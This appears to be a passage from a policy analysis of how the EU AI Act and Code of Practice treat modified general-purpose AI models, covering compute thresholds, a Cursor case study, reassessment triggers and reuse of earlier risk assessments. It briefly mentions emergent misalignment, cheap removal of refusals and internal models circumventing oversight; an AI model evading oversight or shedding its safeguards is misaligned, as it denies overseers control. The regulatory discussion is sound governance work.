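For the largest model in the table, the threshold is fifty times lower for a modifier that doesn't know the original figure than for one that does. The substitute threshold for systemic-risk models doesn't depend on the original model's size, so the gap widens as developers train bigger models. A modifier therefore has good reason to ask the original provider for the figure.

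A modifier that gets no answer may still be able to estimate the training compute. The European Commission describes two methods. One is to multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved during training. The other uses the model's design. For a large, dense language model, in which every parameter (an adjustable weight) is used for every token, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

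The second formula also shows how much data it takes to reach the threshold. Suppose the 5 × 10^26 FLOP model is dense and has 2 trillion parameters. Each training token then takes about 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP, so the developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens. A modifier would reach the threshold after about 14 trillion tokens if it knows the original training compute, or the substitute threshold after about 280 billion if it doesn't.

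If the modifier knows the original model's training compute and trains the whole model in the same way, the number of parameters cancels out and the threshold becomes a third of the original number of training tokens. The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat modifiers of large and small models alike.

Most fine-tuning falls far below either threshold. If the security company in the earlier example trained this model on 5 billion tokens of vulnerability reports and exploit code, the training would use about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than 2% of even the substitute threshold.

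Close to the threshold, the result may depend on which compute the modifier counts. For a systemic-risk model, the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts even if the developer discards the data, so a modifier that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. For other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. Low-precision operations count the same as high-precision ones in both cases.

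Estimates may also be off by up to 30%. If a modifier underestimated its own compute by 30% and overestimated the original model's by 30%, a modification estimated at 18% of the original compute could have used a third. A modifier with a result in that range would be wise to record its assumptions, as the Commission expects of anyone making these estimates.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

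When a modifier becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. The presumption applies even if the modifier intended to make the model smaller or more specialised. The modifier must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact capabilities criterion or the modifier learning that it will.

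The notification deadline can fall before training finishes, or even before it starts. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects providers to estimate their total before a large pre-training run and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. A modifier that has booked enough computing time to exceed a third of the original compute probably already knows it will meet the criterion. In its notification, the modifier has to give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it made the estimate.

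Under Article 52(2), the modifier can argue in its notification that the model should not count as a systemic-risk model. The usual argument would be that the model does not match the most advanced models, which the modifier must prove. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add other information, such as the model's size, training data, expected tools and context length (how much text it can handle at once). As with any systemic-risk model, the modifier cannot use safeguards as an argument.

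The argument is more likely to succeed for an older model, because the standard for "most advanced" rises over time. Someone who modifies a model that only just passed 10^25 FLOP several years ago could show that the result is well behind current models. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, which would help this modifier.

A modifier that contests the classification must still comply with the duties from the moment the model meets the criterion until it learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must first send a draft decision and let the modifier respond. An acceptance can also lapse, and the modifier must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, as they might after another round of training.

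### When the total passes 10^25 FLOP

A modified model can be a systemic-risk model even if the original was not. When a developer builds on existing weights, the European Commission counts the compute used to train those weights toward the new model's total. Suppose a company starts with a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^24 of its own. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the Act presumes the new model has high-impact capabilities. The company has also used far more than a third of the original compute, so it is the new model's provider and has to assess the risks.

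A modifier can also pass 10^25 FLOP without meeting the one-third criterion. If the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier adds 2 × 10^24, the total is again 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification took only 22% as much compute as the original. This can happen only if the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, since 7.5 × 10^24 plus a third of itself is 10^25.

The Guidelines have no specific rule for this case. The Commission could argue that passing the threshold for systemic risk is itself a significant change, which would make the modifier a provider. The modifier could reply that it had stayed below the published criterion. Until the Commission clarifies the point, a modifier in this position would be wise to contact the AI Office before release.

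### A real case: Cursor's Composer models

The coding company Cursor made a modification that seems well above the threshold. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model for software engineering. Users soon discovered that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this after users pressed it for an explanation.

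Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages of further training. Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pre-training on a large, mostly code-based dataset. It then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions, updating all the weights.

The best public evidence of how much compute this took is a remark by Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes him as saying that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original developer, or nine times the threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports the quarter as a share of "pretraining". The figure is rough, but Cursor would fall below the threshold only if the base accounted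 for at least three-quarters of the total.

Moonshot AI has published enough information to estimate the base model's compute. According to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the developers trained the underlying Kimi K2 model on 15 trillion tokens and later added about 15.7 trillion more. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for any one token. The simple formula is intended for dense models, so the active parameters are the better figure to use here:

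6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.7 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate omits reinforcement learning, so the true figure is higher. On this estimate, Kimi K2.5 took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, the total is about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Cursor would then have turned a model below the systemic-risk threshold into one above it, and would have to assess the risks itself.

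This conclusion is uncertain because Robinson may have counted compute that the Commission excludes, such as research experiments that taught the engineers something but did not contribute directly to the model. However, on the same estimate for Kimi K2.5, the total would stay above 10^25 FLOP unless the base model accounted for at least about 59% of it.

The other question is whether Composer 2 is a general-purpose model at all. Cursor describes it as specialised, but it can also search the web, write plans and answer questions. The models that the Commission considers too narrow, such as those that only transcribe speech or play chess, are much more limited, so Cursor would have some difficulty arguing that Composer 2 is too narrow to count.

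The test results also suggest a significant change. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, Cursor ran both models and got scores of 61.7 and 47.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the score Kimi K2.5's developers reported was almost as high as Composer 2's. The improvement was uneven, but the compute criterion and the underlying test of significant change seem to give the same result in this case.

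Cursor went further with Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 and built from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total compute. That would put Cursor's compute at about 17 times the threshold.

Cursor may not remain a modifier for long. The Indian Express reports that Cursor is working with SpaceX's AI division to train a much larger model from scratch. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor has also told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it may phase out Chinese open-weight models. If Cursor releases a model trained from scratch, it will be the original provider and the one-third criterion will no longer matter.

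### Who makes the change when the training runs on someone else's servers?

Several companies may be involved in a single modification. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot AI said that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through a platform hosted by Fireworks AI. Cursor ran the training itself and sent updated weights to Fireworks, which ran the model on practice tasks during reinforcement learning. Cursor is the most natural candidate for the modifier because it decided how the weights changed, although part of the process ran on Fireworks' platform.

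It is harder to tell who has modified a model when it is fine-tuned through an application programming interface (API). The customer uploads training examples, the original provider runs the training on its own servers, and the customer can then use the tuned model but typically never receives the weights. The European Commission would decide case by case who made the modification, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

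The original provider seems better placed to do the assessment because it can screen the customer's data, test the new weights directly and withdraw the modified model if something goes wrong. The customer can only send requests and read the answers. But the customer chooses the data, which can affect the risks more than the amount of compute does. The Commission has left open the possibility of treating the customer as the modifier, perhaps where the original provider only supplies the computing service.

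A customer is unlikely to use more than a third of the original model's training compute, so it will rarely become a provider, whoever counts as having made the change. The classification mainly affects the original provider. If the original provider counts as having made the change, every customer's fine-tuned version becomes part of the original model's lifecycle, and the continuous duty to assess covers them all. A provider with thousands of fine-tuning customers would then need a way to check their versions without fully assessing each one.

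### Is compute the right test?

The main objection to the one-third criterion is that a modifier can change a model's risks substantially with very little compute. The European Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but chose it partly because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it reflects both model size and the amount of training data in a single figure.

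Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. It would keep a compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a review of whether the modification introduces new risks or worsens existing ones. They also recommend Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an established engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection.

One of their examples shows how a compute threshold can miss a harmful modification. A company fine-tunes a model on data that happen to include several news reports of misconduct at one organisation, and the model then falsely accuses someone who works there of a crime. The harm comes from an accidental pattern in the data, so the amount of compute does not predict it. A false accusation against one person is not a systemic risk, but the same reasoning applies to the security company, whose small dataset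 could make a model much better at cyber-attacks.

Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as its provider under the AI Act and as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The company could then have to compensate people harmed by a defective model. The Guidelines cover only the AI Act, so a modifier that stays below the one-third criterion cannot assume it is safe from liability claims.

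The hybrid test would probably identify risky modifications better than compute alone. But it would cost more, because every company that fine-tunes a model would need to review the consequences, and it would be less predictable, because two companies might reach different conclusions about the same change. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that those making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" with all the obligations.

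A lighter version of the test could address part of this problem. For example, only those who modify systemic-risk models might have to review the consequences, since these models have the greatest potential for harm. A company fine-tuning a small model to summarise invoices would then have nothing extra to do.

The European Commission describes its criterion as "primarily forward-looking". In July 2025, the Commission acknowledged that few modifications might meet the criterion, but expected the number to grow as modifiers used more compute. Composer 2, released eight months later, suggests this expectation was reasonable. But the criterion still doesn't cover modifications that use little compute and make a model more dangerous.

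The European Commission has promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) when experience, technology or court rulings make it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. It is also looking for other measures of generality and capability that smaller companies could easily use, and may take benchmarks into account in future. As of May 2026, the Guidelines' download page listed no version later than the July 2025 original.

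## When does a change require a full new assessment?

The provider of a systemic-risk model has to decide whether each change needs a full assessment or only a lighter evaluation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls for a full assessment when the provider has reason to doubt its earlier conclusion that the risks are acceptable.

### Trigger points for lighter-touch evaluations

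In its safety framework, a provider describes and justifies the trigger points for lighter-touch evaluations. Under the Code, it can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. These evaluations don't have to meet a full assessment's standards of rigour and elicitation.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a set of trigger points might look like. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote it for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code. During development, the company runs lighter-touch evaluations:

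- each time the model's effective compute doubles;
- after each phase of post-training;
- before it gives more of its teams access to the model;
- before it gives the model new tools;
- before the model starts running significant internal operations;
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a more efficient algorithm counts as extra compute. A model whose effective compute grows tenfold would pass three doublings and get three tests on that basis alone. METR leaves each developer to justify the trigger points, and doubling seems to be a convention, not a finding about how fast risks grow.

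The provider considers the results of the quick tests together with its monitoring of the released model and reports of serious incidents. If these raise concerns, it widens or deepens the assessment, or starts a full one. This works only if the quick tests can detect the change. A provider that tests only capabilities could miss emergent misalignment.

### Grounds for a full assessment

After release, a provider that follows the Code must repeat the full assessment and update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds:

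- A condition that the provider listed in its Model Report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People use the model or build it into products in materially different ways, or will do so.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
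- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or testers now have much better methods.

Several reasons for a full new assessment can arise without any modification to the model. Customers may find a new use for it, or a competitor's similar model may cause an accident. Better test methods change only the evidence about the model.

It is unclear whether a material change requires a full assessment if it has nothing to do with the risks. Suppose an update makes a model much better at reading old handwriting. Its capabilities have changed materially, but the provider's reasons for accepting the risk of cyber-attacks are as good as before. The second example, read literally, covers this update. But under the Code, providers should also interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A full assessment seems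 unnecessary on that reading. METR takes the stricter approach in its example, where any material change in capabilities leads to a full assessment.

When a provider judges a risk acceptable, it has to leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model's capabilities and for people getting around its safeguards. If a small improvement falls within that margin, the justification still holds. But ten updates that each raise a capability by 4% raise it by almost half, so the provider should compare each new version with the one it last fully assessed. If it compares only with the previous version, it could use up the whole margin without noticing.

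### Conditions that the provider lists in advance

Measure 7.2(2) of the Code requires each Model Report to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions comes true, that is a ground for a new assessment under Measure 7.6.

In the example of the security assistant, the original developer relied on its model's limited skill at finding flaws and on its refusals. It could list three conditions that would undermine this reasoning:

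- the model finds more than a stated share of the unknown flaws in a test collection;
- someone publishes a cheap way to remove its refusals;
- the developer lets customers fine-tune the model on exploit code.

A provider can also base its conditions for a full new assessment on the risk tiers in its framework, which it has to define in measurable terms. METR suggests a tier for models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. A provider could require a new assessment once a model solves four-hour challenges at that rate, which would give the provider time to prepare stronger safeguards before the model reaches the tier.

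Providers write their own conditions, which weakens this mechanism. They can choose a vague condition, such as "the model becomes significantly more dangerous", which adds nothing to the general rule, instead of a test score that would commit them to act. The AI Office receives the Model Report and can object to vague conditions, but it may not know which specific conditions are missing.

A provider also cannot list what it does not foresee. Few developers would have listed emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues reported it, though a provider can reasonably foresee it now. An unforeseen effect may still require a new assessment on one of the other grounds.

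### Deadlines

If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated Model Report, it must finish the report and the full assessment behind it before it offers the changed version on the market. When an update is required on other grounds, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" from when the provider becomes aware of them. The Code does not define this in days, but it describes 20 business days as enough for most individual model evaluations, so a reasonable time is likely to be weeks if the provider has to run new tests.

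The provider cannot simply keep selling the model in the meantime. If it no longer judges the risks acceptable, or can foresee that it soon won't, it must make them acceptable before proceeding. It may have to add safeguards, restrict access, or withdraw or recall the model.

A separate deadline applies to a provider's most capable models on the market. The provider must give the AI Office an updated Model Report on each of them at least every six months, and it has to base the report on a new full assessment even if nothing has gone wrong. Any one of three exceptions lifts this duty:

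- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- the provider will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk that the provider has identified.

The exceptions apply only to the six-month deadline. For example, a provider that is about to release a more capable model still has to reassess the old one after a serious incident.

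Once the provider has approved an updated report internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. If it approves the report on a Monday and releases the changed model on Tuesday, the AI Office may not see the report until the following Monday. The AI Office therefore does not approve changes in advance. It may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it considers the provider to be acting in good faith, but the provider must then send an interim report immediately. The interim report must include the justification for accepting the risks and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

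### Four changes under these rules

| Change | Possible ground | Likely response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug fix that stops the model cutting off long answers | None, unless the bug lowered earlier test scores | Lighter-touch evaluation | The provider's own trigger point |
| A new browsing tool | Changed affordances | Full assessment, unless the last one covered browsing | Before release |
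| A large reinforcement-learning run | Changed capabilities, and perhaps propensities | Full assessment | Before release |
| A discovery that old tests understated the model's ability | Inaccurate earlier assessment | Full assessment | Within a reasonable time |

Most bug fixes need no full assessment, but a fix can expose capabilities that the original tests missed. For example, if a bug cut off the model's answers during those tests, the model may have failed long tasks that it can now complete. The provider should rerun a few of those tasks before deciding that the fix was harmless.

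A browsing tool can add to several risks. It may help a user find missing details about a pathogen, and it may let the model reach live computer systems. The added risk depends on the tool's design, since a tool that only reads a fixed set of news sites gives the model far less freedom than one that can fill in forms and open accounts. The provider may have tested the model with browsing before the original release. The Code requires tests in a full assessment to match the model's expected use, including products the provider plans or is considering. A provider that did this properly may be able to show that its justification already covers the new tool.

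A reinforcement-learning run is the clearest case for a full new assessment, because it is usually meant to make the model more capable. The original provider must do the assessment even though the European Commission still regards the result as the same model. The provider should also test the model during training, since its staff may start using an improved version long before customers do.

The last case involves no change to the model. Suppose a provider tested its model with a budget of 1 million tokens per task, and outside researchers then show that the model performs much better with 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues found such gains in hacking exercises. Users could already get this performance, so the provider has to reassess a risk that may have been too high since release. The deadline has to be longer in this case because the model has already been released, so the provider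 cannot complete the assessment beforehand.

### Is "materially" too vague?

The Code does not define "materially". A provider under pressure to release an update has an incentive to call the change immaterial, and the AI Office may find it hard to prove otherwise afterwards. A numerical trigger, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute or a ten-point gain on a benchmark, would be easier to check and would help companies plan.

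*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, by the civil society organisation The Future Society, argues for clear thresholds based on a classification of updates. The organisation analysed 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. It judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on improving safety and security. On average, updated models scored 10.2% higher than the initial releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning.

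The Future Society classified the updates by type and counted those that added features or expanded the model's deployment, so these figures show that updates can matter, but not that most are dangerous. It proposes comprehensive assessments for updates such as a longer maximum output for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools could have simpler assessments or none.

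A trigger that broad would require a lot of testing. If 61.1% of the 143 updates had required a full assessment, the companies would have done about 87 assessments in 16 months, or roughly one per company per month. If each round of testing took 20 business days, they would have been testing almost continuously. They could reuse earlier work and group updates, but they might also delay useful repairs.

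A narrower trigger based on training compute would miss some of the most important changes, such as a larger token budget or a small fine-tuning run that weakens refusals. Developers could also stop just below the threshold or divide one large update into several small ones. A trigger based on benchmark scores could miss improvements in a model that already scores close to the maximum.

Numerical thresholds also need interpretation. Anthropic (2026) clarified one of its capability thresholds in April, after readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer. The threshold concerned AI doubling the rate of progress in AI research, which a company can measure in many ways.

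It is probably best to use numerical thresholds to trigger lighter-touch evaluations and judgement to decide when a full assessment is needed, as METR does in its example. A doubling of effective compute would then always lead to a lighter-touch evaluation, but a change that doesn't affect compute could still lead to a full assessment. The provider could also include specific scores as conditions in its Model Report, which would make "materially" more precise for that model.

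### The triggers in company frameworks

Developers have also tried numerical triggers. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since moved away from these figures.

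Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Since version 3.0, the policy has relied on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review* describes them as accounts of capabilities, threat scenarios and mitigations. Anthropic said it had become harder to tell when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, which may explain the appeal of a fixed schedule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the reports also give the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment. If those reasons include the argument that its models add little to existing risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

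Scheduled assessments catch slow drift that no single update would reveal. But a schedule alone would leave a sudden change unexamined until the next report, so a company also needs a trigger for assessing changes between reports.

OpenAI bases its triggers on capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" threshold for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" threshold for those that could open up unprecedented new ones. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) covers new and updated deployments that might plausibly reach a threshold without adequate existing safeguards. These can include a decision to publish a model's weights or allow fine-tuning, and a minor update that unexpectedly makes a model much more capable. OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties, published in May 2026, describes the Preparedness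 Framework as the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the closest of the three to the Code. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. That wording is about as vague as the Code's, and it covers new tools and new uses less thoroughly.

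These differences matter less in the EU. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, so all three have committed to the Code's triggers in addition to their own. Meta is not on the list. The Commission warns that companies that don't follow the Code may receive more requests for information, including about modifications throughout a model's life.

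### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. This term is unrelated to the EU's similarly worded test for high-risk systems.

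SB 53 lets developers decide what counts as substantial. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they decide, and must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report. The public can therefore see a large developer's criterion and check whether the company follows it. The EU's Code requires providers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. But SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and it has no equivalent of the Code's rule that a provider must reassess an unchanged model when better tests appear.

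OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process to cover both the California law and the AI Act. It uses "systemic" for the California law's catastrophic risks as well as the AI Act's systemic risks. The process applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the version that the state legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. This would have covered some small but capable models that a threshold based on training compute alone would miss. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so developers will probably be able to use much the same process for both.

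### Older models that keep changing

Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period until 2 August 2027. The European Commission applies this period to a model's entire lifecycle, so updates by the original provider don't end it early.

The rule can require a company to comply sooner for a weaker model than for a stronger one. Suppose a company released one model in June 2025 and made it much more capable with a reinforcement-learning run in 2026. It released another, weaker model in September 2025. If both are systemic-risk models, the company must already have assessed the weaker one, but has until August 2027 to bring the stronger one into compliance. Until then, companies have a reason to keep upgrading an old model instead of releasing a new one, although a new large pre-training run would presumably end this advantage.

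Modifiers don't get this extra time. If another company modifies the June 2025 model heavily enough in 2026 to become a provider, it places a new model on the market after the cut-off date. It would have to comply at once, even though the original provider still has time.

A provider that waits until the deadline of 2 August 2027 will need a complete assessment by then of the versions in use on that date. This may be harder than an ordinary update, because the provider may have no earlier full assessment to draw on and its model may have changed many times since the original tests.

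## What must the new assessment cover, and what can be kept from the old one?

A provider that modifies its own model and reassesses it must cover all of the model's systemic risks, but it can reuse earlier work that is still valid. If another company modifies the model, the law is less clear about whether that company must assess the whole model or only what it changed.

### Does a modifier assess the change or the whole model?

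Under Recital 109 of the AI Act, the obligations of a company that modifies a model "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". Recitals, which form the Act's preamble, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks, has no such limit.

In the Guidelines, the European Commission applies this limit to a modifier's documentation and copyright duties, but it does not say whether the limit also applies to systemic-risk duties.

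Published summaries of the Guidelines differ on whether a modifier's obligations are limited to the modification itself. *General-purpose AI models*, from the law firm CMS, describes them as limited in this way, as does Orrick. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model must comply with all the systemic-risk obligations. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, includes both statements without reconciling them. The narrower summaries are each only a sentence long and may be about models without systemic risk.

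Two reasonable arguments support the narrow reading. First, the recital refers to obligations for providers of general-purpose models, and a systemic-risk model is also a general-purpose model. Second, the Commission gives the modifier this duty because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of so large a change. That reason applies to those effects, but not to risks the original provider has already assessed.

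The argument for the broad reading starts from the recital's only example, adding information about the modification to existing technical documentation. A supplement works well for documentation because the existing documentation remains true of the original model. The Commission also treats the modified model as a systemic-risk model in its own right and expects providers to assess each such model throughout its lifecycle.

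A modifier cannot judge the risk of a change without considering the model's other capabilities. Suppose a cyber-attack has three independent steps: finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, and moving through the network undetected. Further training raises a model's success rate at the first step from 10% to 80%. If the model already succeeds at each of the other steps 90% of the time, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 8% to 65%. If it succeeds at each of them only 10% of the time, the same training raises that chance from 0.1% to 0.8%.

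Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on its total size. A modest increase may be harmless if the original model was well below the provider's limit but unacceptable if it was just under it. The narrow reading therefore makes sense only in a weaker form, in which the modifier judges the risk of the whole model but relies on the original assessment for anything the modification did not change.

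In practice, that comes close to the broad reading, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already lets providers reuse earlier work. The two readings still differ on who is responsible for mistakes in the original assessment. Suppose the original provider underestimated its model's ability to help with biological weapons, and a modifier then trained the model heavily on software. Under the narrow reading, the modifier could argue that it wasn't responsible for the biological risk. The broad reading would make the modifier deal with that risk, even though the original provider missed it, because the modifier has placed a dangerous model on the market. The broad reading seems more likely to prevail, since Article 55 applies to the model, and a modifier would be unwise to plan for a narrower obligation.

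### What "still appropriate" means

Measure 1.2 of the Code lets a provider avoid duplicating parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments" that are still appropriate. This wording fits an original provider, whose upgraded model legally remains the same model, better than a modifier, whose model is new and has no previous assessments. But a recital on proportionality in the Code exempts providers from duplicating assessments that are still appropriate to the model's risks, without restricting this to assessments of the same model. A modifier can reasonably rely on that recital if it can see the original assessment.

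The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. An old result can stop being appropriate because the model has changed, or because better methods have made the old test unsuitable. To apply the rule, a provider can trace each old conclusion back to the facts it relied on and check whether they are still true. For example, if a provider judged biological risk acceptable because its model lacked laboratory knowledge, that conclusion may still hold after a change that weakens the model's refusals. But if the provider relied on the refusals, it has to test them again.

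The table applies this to a typical modification that involves further training.

| Part of the assessment | What usually survives | What to check | What to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks | The four compulsory risks | The reasons for leaving other risks out | The search for risks from new abilities or uses |
| Risk scenarios | Scenarios that don't involve anything that changed | Whether the obstacles in each scenario remain | Scenarios for new abilities, tools or users |
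| Model-independent information | Incident histories, expert interviews | Market analyses and forecasts, which date quickly | The review of any new training data |
| Model evaluations | Test questions, methods and human baselines | Results on subjects far from the new training | Tests of the targeted abilities, refusals and general behaviour, and open-ended testing |
| Risk modelling | The sequence of steps that leads to harm | Whether each step is still as hard as before | Steps that the change made easier, and any new routes |
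| Risk estimate | The severity of a given harm | Whether the model could now cause harm on a larger scale | The probability of harm |
| Acceptance decision | The provider's own criteria | Whether there is still a risk tier above the model | The decision itself, including the safety margin |
| Safeguards | Measures that the same provider still runs | Filters designed around the old model | Anything that another company ran |

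Some of these entries differ when the change involves no training. If a provider only adds a browsing tool, its tests of the model without tools remain valid, but its scenarios and its tests of what the model can do online need new work. If a modifier only quantises a model, the scenarios may hardly change, but the modifier needs to repeat the refusal tests and check that supposedly unlearned knowledge has not returned.

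### From the list of risks to the estimate

Every provider must keep the four compulsory risks on its list, so the remaining task is to identify any others. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, non-discrimination and democratic processes, and risks from non-consensual intimate images. A provider of a text-only model may have had good reason to leave such images off its list, but a modifier that adds image generation has to consider them again. The Code also lists possible sources of risk, which can serve as a checklist. These include less obvious ones, such as the number of users, the level of human oversight and how easily an attacker can remove a model's safeguards.

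Scenarios need the same kind of review. In one scenario from METR's example framework, an AI system discovers several exploits that can get past well-defended systems and packages them into a worm that spreads through critical infrastructure. The original developer of the model behind the security assistant could have considered this remote because the model had limited skill at finding flaws. After the training on exploit code, this scenario would be one of the most important to examine. A scenario about growing a pathogen could probably stay as it was, although the company would need to check any refusals that the scenario depended on.

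Model-independent information is the easiest part of the old assessment to keep. The Code defines it as information that is not tied to one model and can inform assessments of several. It includes market analyses, historical incident data, forecasts and expert interviews. But the Code's examples also include reviews of training data, such as checks for signs of poisoning or tampering. A modifier that adds data has to review that data itself, since nobody else has examined it as training data.

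Results from old evaluations are harder to keep, although an old test can occasionally cover a new version. The Code requires testers to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. If the original provider tested a model after removing its refusals and fine-tuning it on exploit code, the result would be a reasonable guide to a later version with similar training, even if that version refused fewer requests. This will mostly help original providers with their own small updates, because a modification large enough to make another company a provider will usually involve far more training than any tester tried.

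Even when old results cover the new model's abilities, the provider needs to do some new testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code requires every full set of evaluations to include open-ended testing for this purpose. The provider cannot reuse the old open-ended testing, because it was done on a different model and could not have found behaviour that the modification introduced, such as emergent misalignment.

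A provider can usually keep the structure of its risk model and change the numbers. The three steps in the cyber-attack example remain the same after further training, and only the success rate of the first step needs updating. The severity of a particular harm may not change, since a week-long power cut does the same damage whichever model contributed to it. But if the modified model can attack many more targets at once, the provider also has to reconsider how severe the outcome could be.

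The Code lets providers express their estimates in words, such as "moderate", or in a matrix that combines a probability with an impact. Broad categories can hide a real increase. A rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.8% is eightfold, but a provider might call both "unlikely". Providers should therefore compare the evidence behind the old and new estimates, even if the labels match.

### The decision and the records

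A provider cannot reuse the decision that the risks are acceptable, because any new estimate could change it. An original provider can apply its existing criteria, but a modifier that follows the Code needs its own safety framework. It must approve that framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. A software company that has never written a framework would have to write one while still testing the model.

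The framework must define measurable risk tiers for each compulsory risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. If a modification moves the model into the highest defined tier, the provider must define a higher one and describe the safeguards needed there. The provider must also decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. A modifier that has tested only cyber risk can't decide this without evidence on the other compulsory risks, which is another difficulty for the narrow reading.

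For each part it keeps, a provider would be wise to record which version of the model the old evidence came from, what the conclusion depended on and why the modification didn't affect it. The Code already requires providers to track the key decisions in their assessments. In its Model Report, a provider can refer to information it has previously given the AI Office instead of repeating it. A modifier has given the AI Office nothing about the original model, so it can't refer to the original provider's findings in this way.

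### Safeguards that stay behind

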